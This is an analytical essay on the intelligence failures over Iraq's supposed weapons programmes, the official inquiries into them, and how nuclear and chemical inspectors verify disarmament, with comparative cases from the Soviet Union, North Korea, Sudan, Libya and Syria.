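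UNMOVIC found a small number of empty chemical warheads. It also ruled that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March. The estimate had been right about the missiles, but the inspectors found no active chemical or biological programme. On 7 March ElBaradei reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and said the tubes were probably for rockets. Blix told the Council the same day that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years.

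These results should have counted for more than a routine clean inspection, because the inspectors were testing specific claims. For example, American analysts had named the Amiriyah vaccine institute as a site for making biological agents, but inspectors found no sign of such work there. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, many analysts attributed this to inexperienced inspectors and Iraqi deception. When the IAEA rejected the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges, the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling the IAEA.

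Washington and London had also demanded that Iraq prove it had disarmed, which a search for weapons could not do. Security Council Resolution 1441, passed in November 2002, gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and required a full account of its programmes. Blix reported that Iraq had still not accounted for quantities of anthrax and the nerve agent VX. Iraq had few records to offer because it had destroyed its weapons in secret in 1991. Governments that wanted proof of disarmament could therefore read the inspection reports as evidence of defiance.

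Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the war, which reported in 2016, found that at the end of January 2003 the prime minister, Tony Blair, had accepted an American timetable for military action by mid-March. That timetable did not allow the months Blix said he needed. The inspectors left on 18 March and the invasion began two days later.

### Four inquiries

The official inquiries broadly agree about what went wrong with the intelligence, but they were not all free to ask the same questions. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent a year interviewing more than 200 people and reading the reports behind the estimate. Its staff tried to judge the analysts on what they knew in 2002, ignoring what investigators had found since the war. The White House refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefings, and the committee postponed examining how officials had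 used intelligence.

The Silberman-Robb commission saw the briefings on Iraqi weapons and wrote, in the letter accompanying its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), that they had overstated the case through eye-catching headlines and repetition. But the order that created the commission did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. Butler's committee worked in private and concentrated on the intelligence itself, tracing British reports back to their sources. Chilcot's inquiry had seven years, access to government papers and a remit that included Blair's decisions.

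| Inquiry | Scope on leaders' use of intelligence | Main finding | Finding on pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004 | Postponed | Most major judgements overstated the evidence or lacked support | No evidence that it caused the errors |
| Butler, 2004 | Limited, mainly the government's published dossier | The dossier went to the outer limits of the intelligence and omitted warnings about its weakness | No deliberate distortion |
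| WMD Commission, 2005 | Excluded | The agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements | No analyst changed a judgement because of it |
| Chilcot, 2016 | Included | Leaders presented the threat with unjustified certainty and went to war before exhausting peaceful options | No improper influence by Blair's office on the dossier's text |

Butler also recorded surprise that neither officials nor intelligence staff had reassessed their sources in early 2003, even though new evidence was arriving every week as the inspectors kept finding nothing. This is perhaps the most damaging observation in any of the reports, because it does not depend on hindsight.

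### Missing evidence as proof of concealment

Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and analysts suspected that it still had weapons. The WMD Commission blamed them for turning that suspicion into a presumption that almost no evidence could overturn, but not for the suspicion itself.

A CIA memorandum on the mobile factories shows how this happened. Its authors wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". Suppose the analysts began 80 per cent sure that the factories existed, and thought that Iraq was good enough at hiding them for a search to fail 70 per cent of the time. If there were no factories, a search would always fail. After one failed search the probability should have been

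(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1) = 74 per cent

The fall is small because the analysts expected most searches to fail anyway. If they thought Iraq's concealment was perfect, the probability would stay at 80 per cent. But a failed search could not raise it, however skilled Iraq was at hiding weapons. Unlike an empty search, evidence that Iraq was hiding something, such as an official snatching a document, could raise the probability, though Iraq had other reasons for secrecy.

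The same presumption affected which sources the agencies believed. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies tended to assume that sources who denied Iraq had weapons were lying or ignorant, while they treated those who reported weapons as valuable. Collectors had instructions to find out where the weapons were, but not whether they existed. Sources chosen this way would agree with one another whether or not Iraq had weapons.

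The political scientist Robert Jervis accepted many of these criticisms in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), but thought the inquiries had gone too far in assuming that, because the answer was wrong, bad reasoning must explain it. He argued that better analysis would have made the judgements less certain without reversing them. The idea that Saddam had destroyed his weapons and then failed to prove it would have struck most readers as ingenious and unlikely, and little direct evidence supported it.

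Jervis is persuasive about chemical and biological weapons. Without Curveball and the tankers, an honest analyst in 2002 would probably have written that Iraq might well have kept some old weapons and that there was little recent information. His argument is weaker for the nuclear programme. The purpose of the tubes was largely a technical question, and the facts needed to answer it were available. Careful work would have discredited the main evidence for the programme and led to a judgement close to INR's dissent. But even INR thought Iraq was making some effort towards a bomb, and the Survey Group found no sign of such an effort.

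### Did political pressure shape the judgements?

Every analyst who spoke to the commission about pressure denied having changed a conclusion because of it. Other evidence supports their denials. Intelligence services in several other countries made their own assessments and also thought Iraq had banned weapons. American estimates of the biological threat began to rise in 2000, under President Clinton, when Curveball started talking. Jervis points out that the Bush administration pressed hardest for evidence of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, the claim the CIA resisted most.

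But people can influence a judgement without ordering anyone to change it. A senior intelligence officer told the WMD Commission that, by the time of the estimate, analysts increasingly believed that war was inevitable. A Department of Energy analyst admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. This may explain why the department rejected the tubes as evidence yet accepted the conclusion that others had drawn from them. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre described managers who rewarded agreement. After the war, two analysts who pressed for corrections said that their superiors had made them leave the centre.

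It is hard to know how much of this was specific to Iraq. In a 2004 survey, 17 per cent of the weapons centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytical branch. The commission took this as a sign of a general problem with conformity. Staff who had just watched colleagues leave might also have been cautious about answering.

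Senators on the committee disagreed over whether analysts had faced pressure to reach certain conclusions (CNN, 2004). In June 2008, the committee issued a second report, which examined officials' own statements and found that the intelligence available at the time did not support several specific claims about Iraqi weapons (Arms Control Association, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). Ten members backed the report and five opposed it (U.S. Government Publishing Office). The committee's chairman, John D. Rockefeller, said the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or non-existent (Federation of American Scientists, *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*).

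Politicians probably did not create the belief that Iraq had weapons, which most analysts sincerely held. But the expectation of war made that belief harder to question, and leaders then left out many of the remaining doubts when they spoke in public.

### Could the war have been rational without good evidence?

Both explanations assume that the quality of the intelligence mattered to the decision. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offer a reason to doubt this in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a weaker state can invest in weapons that would greatly increase its power, and a stronger state can attack to prevent this. If the stronger state can see the investment, the threat of attack deters it and there is no war. But a weaker state that can hide the investment may be tempted to build the weapons in secret, and the stronger state, knowing this, may attack without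 conclusive evidence.

A simplified version shows how an innocent state can be attacked. Suppose a preventive war would certainly succeed and do the stronger state 1 unit of harm, while a rival's bomb would do it 10. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a secret programme is above 10 per cent. As in Avenhaus's inspection game, no fixed pair of choices is stable. The two states settle where, in cases without clear evidence, the chance of a secret programme is exactly 10 per cent and the stronger state sometimes attacks. Nine in ten of those attacks would be on states with no programme. If war did 5 units of harm instead of 1, only half would be. A government that expects to win with little harm to itself will therefore attack more innocent states.

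Some American officials seemed to have a very low threshold for acting. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney had said in November 2001 that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. An official who applied that standard to Iraq would have responded the same way if the estimate had used "may have" instead of "has".

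The model is less convincing as a defence of the decision. The war cost far more than its planners expected, and a realistic estimate would have made the threshold for war much higher. Waiting would also have done fairly little harm in March 2003. Inspectors in Iraq were improving the evidence every week, and the agencies did not expect an Iraqi bomb before 2007 unless Iraq obtained the material from abroad. Even a government with a low threshold for war gains from waiting a few months if it can learn more in that time and the danger will not grow much.

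Debs and Monteiro can explain why leaders might have fought on weak evidence, but those leaders argued for the war by telling the public that the weapons existed. If they had said there was perhaps a one in ten chance of a secret nuclear programme, legislators and allies could have asked what the war would cost and whether the inspectors might settle the question first.

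## Did the lesson of 1991 cause the mistake of 2003?

People often tell the two Iraqi failures as a single story, in which intelligence agencies missed a real nuclear programme before 1991, resolved never to be fooled again, and in 2002 saw programmes that did not exist. The official inquiries partly support this. The WMD Commission called the 1991 discovery "humbling" and wrote that it "exercised a major influence" on American assessments for years afterwards. Its co-chairman, Laurence Silberman, said analysts had worked from assumptions "based on what they had seen in 1991" (RFE/RL, 2005). In Britain, Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Committee of Privy Counsellors, 2004) found that assessments tended to be "coloured by over-reaction to previous errors".

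The committee added that past underestimates had influenced analysts for longer than past overestimates, some of which had been large. In November 1990 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's joint assessments, relied on a single intelligence report to put Iraq's stock of chemical agent at 15,000 to 22,000 tonnes. It soon cut this to between 6,000 and 10,000 tonnes, assuming that Iraq's plants had run at full capacity for two years. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes over the whole programme, though UNSCOM could not fully verify the figure. British analysts had also thought Iraq might have up to 150 Al Abbas missiles, but Iraq declared 17.

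The British had badly underestimated one Iraqi programme and probably overestimated two others, but they remembered the underestimate. After May 1991 they also stopped explaining in their papers that the chemical figure was a worst case, so anyone who compared Iraq's declarations with that figure would have concluded that Iraq was hiding something.

### What analysts should have learned

Some extra suspicion was justified. Suppose an analyst in 1990 gave even odds that Iraq had a hidden programme, and thought a search would miss such a programme 20 per cent of the time. If a search found nothing, the probability should have fallen to

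(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17 per cent

In 1991 the analyst learns that Iraq had hidden a programme employing thousands of people, and decides that searches miss 80 per cent of the time. An empty search now leaves the probability at

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44 per cent

The experience of 1991 was a good reason to be slow to clear Iraq, but not to be confident that it had weapons. Iraq's past efforts also justified a higher initial estimate of the probability that it had them, though a government's ambitions in the 1980s are weak evidence of what its factories were making in 2002. Analysts should mainly have learned from 1991 how little they could see of Iraq's weapons programmes.

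The October 2002 estimate came close to admitting this on page 13, where it said that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War. It had already stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

### Other possible causes

The inspectors' departure in 1998 is an obvious alternative explanation for the mistake of 2003. The WMD Commission quotes a senior policymaker who said that the agencies were "running on fumes" afterwards. In Britain, UNSCOM's reports had supplied most of the information behind assessments of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chairman of the council that produces American intelligence estimates, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that UNSCOM came to know more about Iraq than any government did. She adds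 that in the later 1990s it began to doubt that large stocks remained. American analysts stayed more suspicious than UNSCOM, though they had little new information.

The attacks of September 2001 are another possible cause. Tony Blair told Butler's inquiry that he had raised weapons proliferation with President Bush in February 2001, but that after the attacks "it took on a completely different aspect". Blair was mainly describing a change in what he was prepared to tolerate, which would lower his decision threshold without making Iraqi weapons any more likely to exist. The attacks may also have affected what analysts wrote, since the WMD Commission thought analysts felt obliged afterwards to report even fairly unlikely threats.

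Political demand is another possible cause. Cirincione and Alexis (2004) argue in *A Job Half Done* that if the agencies' working habits were to blame, their assessments should have gone wrong as soon as inspections ended. Instead, the published American assessments stayed fairly reasonable until 2002 and then changed abruptly. They point to Vice President Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence and the Pentagon's separate intelligence operation. They also note how quickly the agencies wrote the estimate and how many dissents it contained. They concede that the sudden shift suggests political influence but does not prove it.

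### What would separate the causes?

Each explanation predicts something different. If the memory of 1991 was enough to cause the mistake, suspicion should have stayed high throughout the 1990s and been greatest about nuclear weapons. If the loss of inspectors was decisive, judgements should have begun to worsen in 1999. If the September attacks had an effect, it should appear in late 2001, even without new evidence about Iraq. The effect of political demand should appear mainly in 2002, when leaders needed a public case.

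The two inquiries record enough classified judgements to check the timing:

| Date | Country | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| October 1991 | Britain | Without the war, Iraq could have had a bomb by 1993, at least two years earlier than previously thought |
| August 1995 | Britain | Iraq is unlikely to have a significant secret stock of chemical weapons |
| June 1996 | Britain | Iraq has probably not accounted for all its chemical weapons and equipment |
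| October 1997 | United States | There is no firm evidence that Iraq has restarted its nuclear programme |
| December 1997 | Britain | Iraq could revive a significant biological weapons capability within months |
| January 1999 | Britain | Iraq could make biological agents within weeks |
| April 2000 | Britain | There is clear evidence of continuing biological weapons work |
| February 2002 | Britain | Iraq could make significant quantities of biological agents within days |

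The memory of 1991 alone cannot explain this pattern. British estimates of Iraq's capabilities fell for about four years after the surprise, and the Americans saw no major steps towards a nuclear revival until 2001. British suspicion began rising again in 1996. When Butler's committee asked why, officials cited Hussein Kamel's defection, gaps in Iraq's accounts of its biological programme, and its refusal to cooperate. They had just learned that Iraq had lied to inspectors since the war. The discoveries of 1995 may therefore have hardened British opinion more than those of 1991 did.

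The timing also counts against the September 2001 attacks as the main cause of the belief in weapons. The British judgement of April 2000 relied heavily on the source the Americans called Curveball, who reported mobile biological factories. American analysts began to change their minds about the nuclear programme in March 2001, when they learned of the aluminium tubes. Cirincione and Alexis relied on unclassified assessments, so the change looked more sudden to them than it was.

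They are right, though, that the last step was large. By October 2002 neither the tubes nor Curveball's claims were new, yet the agencies had grown more confident. The expectation of war helps explain this. Analysts told the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon face whatever Iraq had. Assuming the worst is sensible when deciding whether soldiers need gas masks, but not when deciding whether to go to war. The estimate did not disclose that analysts had leaned this way.

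The pattern of errors also fits poorly with the idea that the lesson of 1991 caused the mistake of 2003. The surprise of 1991 was mainly about nuclear weapons, but the Committee of Privy Counsellors praised Britain's nuclear assessments as "thorough, balanced and measured". Analysts had explained where earlier assessments went wrong and considered alternatives. The committee found more worst-case thinking in the assessments of chemical and biological weapons, which are easier to hide behind dual-use equipment.

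The link with 1991 is clearest in the United States, where the nuclear judgement went badly wrong. The National Intelligence Council later wrote that analysts in 2002 feared that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". CIA nuclear analysts said that, given Iraq's record of deception and its purchases, only a very well-placed source could have persuaded them that it was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. But experts at the Department of Energy and the State Department knew the same history, and they rejected the tubes as evidence. The IAEA also rejected them, though it had more reason than anyone to be embarrassed about 1991.

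The analysts' explanations also need some caution, because someone who has made a disastrous mistake would rather blame excessive vigilance than deference to a president. Foreign intelligence services also believed in the weapons, but this adds little support, because the services had shared reports and even analysis without revealing sources, and some of their agreement came from the same informants. A better test would be to give the 2002 evidence to analysts who had never heard of the 1991 surprise, but such analysts would be hard to find now.

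The lesson of 1991 probably contributed to the mistake of 2003, but less than people usually claim. Memories of 1991, reinforced by Iraq's later lies, explain why a lack of evidence did so little to reassure the intelligence agencies. Many of them became confident only because of false reports, and the approach of war made it harder to go back and check.

### How inspectors responded to 1991

The IAEA had been fooled by the same programme. It responded by trusting states somewhat less, but it also found better ways to check them.

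One was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe a cotton cloth over walls and machines and send it to a laboratory. Handling uranium or plutonium scatters particles that are extremely hard to clean up. A grain of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across holds about 13 billion uranium atoms. That is enough for a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, to measure how enriched the uranium is. If an operator says a plant makes fuel enriched to 4 per cent and inspectors find grains on its floor enriched to 60 per cent, the operator has to explain the difference.

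Sampling reduces missed violations wherever inspectors can get in, and it can also reduce false accusations by supporting an honest state's account. A positive result still needs interpreting, because a second-hand machine can carry particles from its previous owner.

Satellite photographs let inspectors search places they have never visited. Sharp commercial images became available at the end of 1999. They can reveal an undeclared building or help a team plan a visit, so they mainly reduce missed violations. But Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, wrote that images were far from enough to show whether nuclear work was going on. Without a visit, they can add to false accusations, as the pictures of trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots did.

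Governments also became more willing to share intelligence. According to Baute, they saw that a sensitive tip could lead to a dramatic discovery and that inspectors could keep a secret. Such information helps inspectors find hidden work, but defectors can invent stories and documents can be forged. Inspectors who can check a tip can also clear the accused state, as the IAEA did when it found that the papers about uranium from Niger were forged. Baute thought inspectors on the ground could easily have resolved many of the worries that defectors and photographs raised between 1998 and 2002.

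The Additional Protocol turned some of these methods into legal rights. A state that accepts it must describe much more than its nuclear material, including its fuel-cycle research, its uranium mines, the buildings on each nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can then visit to check for undeclared material or resolve an inconsistency, normally with 24 hours' notice, though two hours can be enough on a nuclear site they are already inspecting. They can also take environmental samples, but they still can't go anywhere they like at any time.

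With the 5 per cent prior used earlier, clean results could never bring the chance of cheating below about 2.6 per cent while half of violations were beyond the inspectors' reach. If wider access cut that share to a tenth, the floor would fall to

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.5 per cent

Honest states benefit as well, because a clean record would then count for more.

The last change was to judge the state as a whole. Inspectors used to evaluate each facility separately, so a country could pass at every one while nobody connected its suspicious purchases and research. Analysts now compare a state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and published research. They also work out how the state could obtain bomb material and look for signs of each route. The IAEA needs this analysis to draw the broader of its yearly conclusions, which covers undeclared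 as well as declared material.

This makes it harder to miss a scattered programme, but it also makes inspectors' work more like that of intelligence analysts. People who already suspect a country can fit almost any purchase into a pattern. Some governments, including Russia's, have objected that the approach gives the agency too much discretion. Before the change, the Office of Technology Assessment had acknowledged that every safeguards system involves some subjectivity. Baute's remedy, which is sensible but depends on people following it, was to use experts from different countries, have more than one specialist on sensitive subjects, and keep looking for information that might contradict the first answer.

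### The North Korean samples

The first big success came in North Korea, five years before the Additional Protocol existed. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor, and that it had done so only once, in 1990. An inspector's recollections, published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, describe a "chemical laboratory" bigger than a standard plant for extracting plutonium. The inspectors were uneasy and took many samples.

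Radioactive decay gave them a way to date the work. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemists remove nearly all the americium when they separate plutonium from used fuel. It then builds up again at a known rate. After *t* years, ignoring the much slower decay of the americium itself, the ratio of the two is

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

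In 1992, material separated in 1991 would contain about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241. Material separated in 1990 would contain about 10, and material from 1989 about 16. A mixture would give a misleading average age, so inspectors needed separate samples. The results pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Inspectors could also compare the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium from one batch of fuel should therefore have the same mix of isotopes as the traces left in that batch's waste. The IAEA found a mismatch between North Korea's declared plutonium and its waste, which implied the existence of plutonium the inspectors had not seen.

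The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not by how much. Albright (1994) reports in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that the IAEA couldn't tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Drawing also on information from intelligence agencies, he estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms. The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kilograms, so the country might have had enough for a bomb or been well short.

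More waste samples could have narrowed the range. At a meeting that began in November 1992, the IAEA asked for access to the underground level of a building its officials had visited in September. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, after the United States showed the Board satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

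The episode is strong evidence that inspectors with better tests can catch a lie without treating every gap in a state's records as proof of one. It also shows that sampling works only where inspectors have access. They could enter the laboratory because North Korea had declared it, but they could not make the government open anything else.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds a similar difference across the wider record. Basic safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but no major failure is known in a state that also had an Additional Protocol in force. This is encouraging, but only a few attempts to cheat the strongest systems are known. States that mean to cheat can also decline to sign the Protocol, and the record excludes any violations that inspectors never found.

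### Did inspectors do better in 2003 because they had better tests?

The lesson of 1991 partly caused the mistake of 2003, but comparing the intelligence agencies with the inspectors is unfair because the agencies had far less to work with. Under Security Council resolutions, the inspectors in Iraq had powers that no Additional Protocol provides. The IAEA also had detailed files from the 1990s on Iraqi sites, equipment and staff. Baute writes that within three months the IAEA was able to deal with most of the concerns that governments had raised.

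Better information cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the agencies could read what the inspectors reported in early 2003 but dismissed much of it or failed to reconsider their judgements. The Committee of Privy Counsellors quotes Hans Blix as later admitting to "gut feelings" that Iraq was still engaged in prohibited activities. He kept these to himself and warned the Security Council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed. He shared the agencies' suspicion, but the rules he worked under did not let him treat a suspicion as a finding.

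Those rules were easier to follow because inspectors did not have to decide what to do. A president who waited and was wrong would answer for the consequences, while Blix could ask for more months. Baute adds that having 137 member states kept the IAEA independent of any single political line. Baute had an interest in defending his own office, but its nuclear findings held up.

The inspectors' restraint mattered most where their tests were weakest. Isotope analysis could date a batch of plutonium but could not show how much anthrax Iraq had poured into the ground in 1991.

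### Did 2003 make later judgements too cautious?

Laipson warned in 2005 that lost confidence in intelligence might bring "delays or reluctance to act". A case that seemed to fit came in the spring of 2007, when Israel showed American officials photographs taken inside a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. The photographs showed a nearly finished reactor of the same general type as the one at Yongbyon.

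American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea had helped Syria with it. They had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a warhead. President Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, that he told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies said it was part of a weapons programme. He proposed exposing the reactor and using diplomacy to get rid of it.

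This was clearly better analysis than that of the aluminium tubes. In 2002 many analysts had inferred what Iraq intended from what the tubes could do. In 2007 they treated capability and intention as separate questions and told the president how much they knew about each. The WMD Commission had already noticed in 2005 that newer American estimates were more candid about gaps and weak sources.

"Low confidence" described how little direct evidence the agencies had. It did not mean that a weapons purpose was unlikely, though a reader might take it that way. Syria had built the reactor in secret, and it seemed badly suited to generating electricity or doing research, so anyone who asked what else it could be for would have put the probability of a weapons purpose quite high. Requiring the agencies to find a separation plant or a warhead as well meant waiting for a later stage of the programme.

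Iraq may have raised Bush's threshold for attacking, but he had other reasons to hold back. American forces were already fighting two wars, and an attack might have started another. The reactor was not yet running, which left some time for diplomacy, though bombing it after it started could have spread radioactive material. Vice President Cheney, who had been through the same intelligence failure over Iraq, still argued for an American strike. One case with this many possible explanations cannot show that American intelligence had become too cautious in general.

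Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007. Syria cleared the site and put up a new building, but IAEA inspectors who visited in June 2008 found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

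## Do other cases show the same two errors?

Outside Iraq, governments have also missed a huge weapons programme and accused others of work they were not doing. In North Korea, they came close to making both errors at once. The accusation about the reactor in the Syrian desert, however, proved true.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The British draft had included them, but American and Soviet negotiators took them out, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971, just before the treaty was signed, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its germ-weapons programme. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the programme's eventual size at 40 to 50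 facilities and about 65,000 staff, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

Western suspicions grew after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 68 people by the National Security Archive's count. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American analysts thought that a military laboratory had released the spores, and an assessment now published in the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* found no other explanation adequate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues tested the two accounts. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military site, and that livestock had died further along the same line, a pattern that tainted meat would not explain.

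During the 1980s, American intelligence reports described at least seven Soviet military sites and an effort to engineer new pathogens. Both were real, but the CIA's arms control chief, Doug MacEachin, said the reports "went beyond the evidence too many times". British and American officials also tended to assume that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological weapons. They learned how wrong they were in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

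His account gave Western governments specific sites to ask about, and their experts began visiting in January 1991. Soviet staff had memorised cover stories and hidden whatever they could move, but the visitors still saw chambers for testing germ aerosols with explosives, and much heavier protection against infection than the work described to them required. They left more suspicious than when they arrived (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*).

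President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether or when it ended. Leitenberg noted in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

The United States had meanwhile given Soviet leaders grounds for a false accusation of their own. President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, but until mid-1971 an American double agent fed Moscow stories that it was secretly continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and became convinced that these stories did not affect the Soviet decision. Still, Soviet managers told many of their scientists that their work was defending the country against American germ weapons.

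### Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 the New York Times reported that thousands of North Koreans were digging into a mountainside, at a site later identified as Kumchang-ri. American officials suspected a hidden reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Either would have broken the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its known plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil and new power reactors. Quinones (1998), in *North Korea's "New" Nuclear Site*, complained that within weeks sensational stories had made a country close to famine look like an awesome nuclear power.

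The suspicion had some basis. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working at the site, and the site's dams and pipeline could have cooled a reactor. But in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst, thinks that strong prior beliefs also played a part, and recalls that the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. Someone already certain that a hidden plant exists can easily mistake a large hole in a mountain for it.

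North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. The Arms Control Association reported that North Korea dropped that demand, and that the United States agreed to support a potato-growing project while continuing to send large amounts of food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. In May 1999 a team of fourteen spent three days measuring and filming every underground area at the site. According to the official report reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), most of the tunnels were bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

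American experts concluded that the site was unsuitable for a reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium, though according to FAS's *Kumchangni*, they added that substantial changes could make it usable. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) announced that a second team had found the tunnels still empty a year later.

The accusation about the tunnels was false, but the belief behind it was partly right. In the late 1990s American officials received reports that North Korea was getting centrifuge technology from Pakistan, and by November 2002 the CIA thought North Korea was building an enrichment plant. Experts argued about this for years, as posts collected in Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's uranium* show, until North Korea showed visiting Americans a centrifuge plant in 2010. The IAEA has since reported a new enrichment building at Yongbyon with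 room for up to 28 cascades, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

More suspicion would not have helped in 1998, because the analysts were already suspicious. They were looking for another reactor site like Yongbyon, but centrifuges can enrich uranium without a reactor or a river to cool it.

### Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, three days after the New York Times story about the tunnels, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa two weeks earlier. American officials said the factory made EMPTA, a chemical used to produce the nerve agent VX, and had ties to Osama bin Laden.

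The main physical evidence was one soil sample that a CIA agent collected near the plant. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) notes that officials disclosed almost nothing about how the laboratory analysed it. An American official quoted by The Independent also found it suspicious that the plant appeared to sell no products, but it was an important supplier of medicines.

In a declassified American paper released by the Clinton Library (2026), analysts connected the factory to fears about Iraq and bin Laden. They doubted that Sudan could make VX without foreign help, and thought Iraq was the likely source because it was the only other country they knew of that had tried to make VX from EMPTA. They also traced business links between the factory's owner and associates of bin Laden, but noted that a few intelligence sources denied any connection between the owner and bin Laden himself.

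After the strike, the chemist Thomas Tullius, working for the plant's owner, took samples from 13 places at the site, including a septic tank that had collected chemicals from the whole plant. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported that laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product in the samples. American officials refused to let independent analysts check the US evidence. Human Rights Watch (1998) called for an inspection and pointed out that the soil sample could show only that EMPTA had been there months before the attack.

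A former al-Qaeda member, Jamal al-Fadl, later testified in an American court that the group had been involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. The New York Review of Books called this striking but partial corroboration. His testimony supports the suspicion about Khartoum more than the accusation against the factory, which was probably false. Even if the soil test was sound, the harm from a mistaken missile strike would far outweigh the effort of taking a second sample.

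### Libya

IAEA inspectors had missed Libya's effort to enrich uranium, although the country had been under safeguards since the early 1980s. Intelligence agencies, however, were watching Libya's dealings with a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and in October 2003 Britain and others intercepted a large shipment of centrifuge parts. Two months later Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It then handed over a complete set of drawings for a nuclear bomb, also from Pakistan, that no Western agency had known about.

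Two weapons engineers, including Kelley, checked Libya's claim that it had never tried to build a nuclear bomb. Kelley describes the effort as modest, at about 30 person-days in the field. No government briefed them, so they worked out from the drawings what equipment and explosives a bomb-maker would need, then asked to visit every site where Libya had them. Libya opened about 20 sites, including missile factories, but refused to provide financial records, apparently to protect officials from evidence of corruption. The engineers concluded that Libya's claim was largely true.

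Libya's voluntary disarmament deserves its reputation as a model for nuclear weapons, but its chemical declaration was incomplete. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities reported artillery shells filled with mustard agent that his government had hidden for about seven years. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the global ban on such weapons, confirmed the find in early 2012.

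### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these chemicals left Syria by ship in June 2014, and contractors and governments destroyed them.

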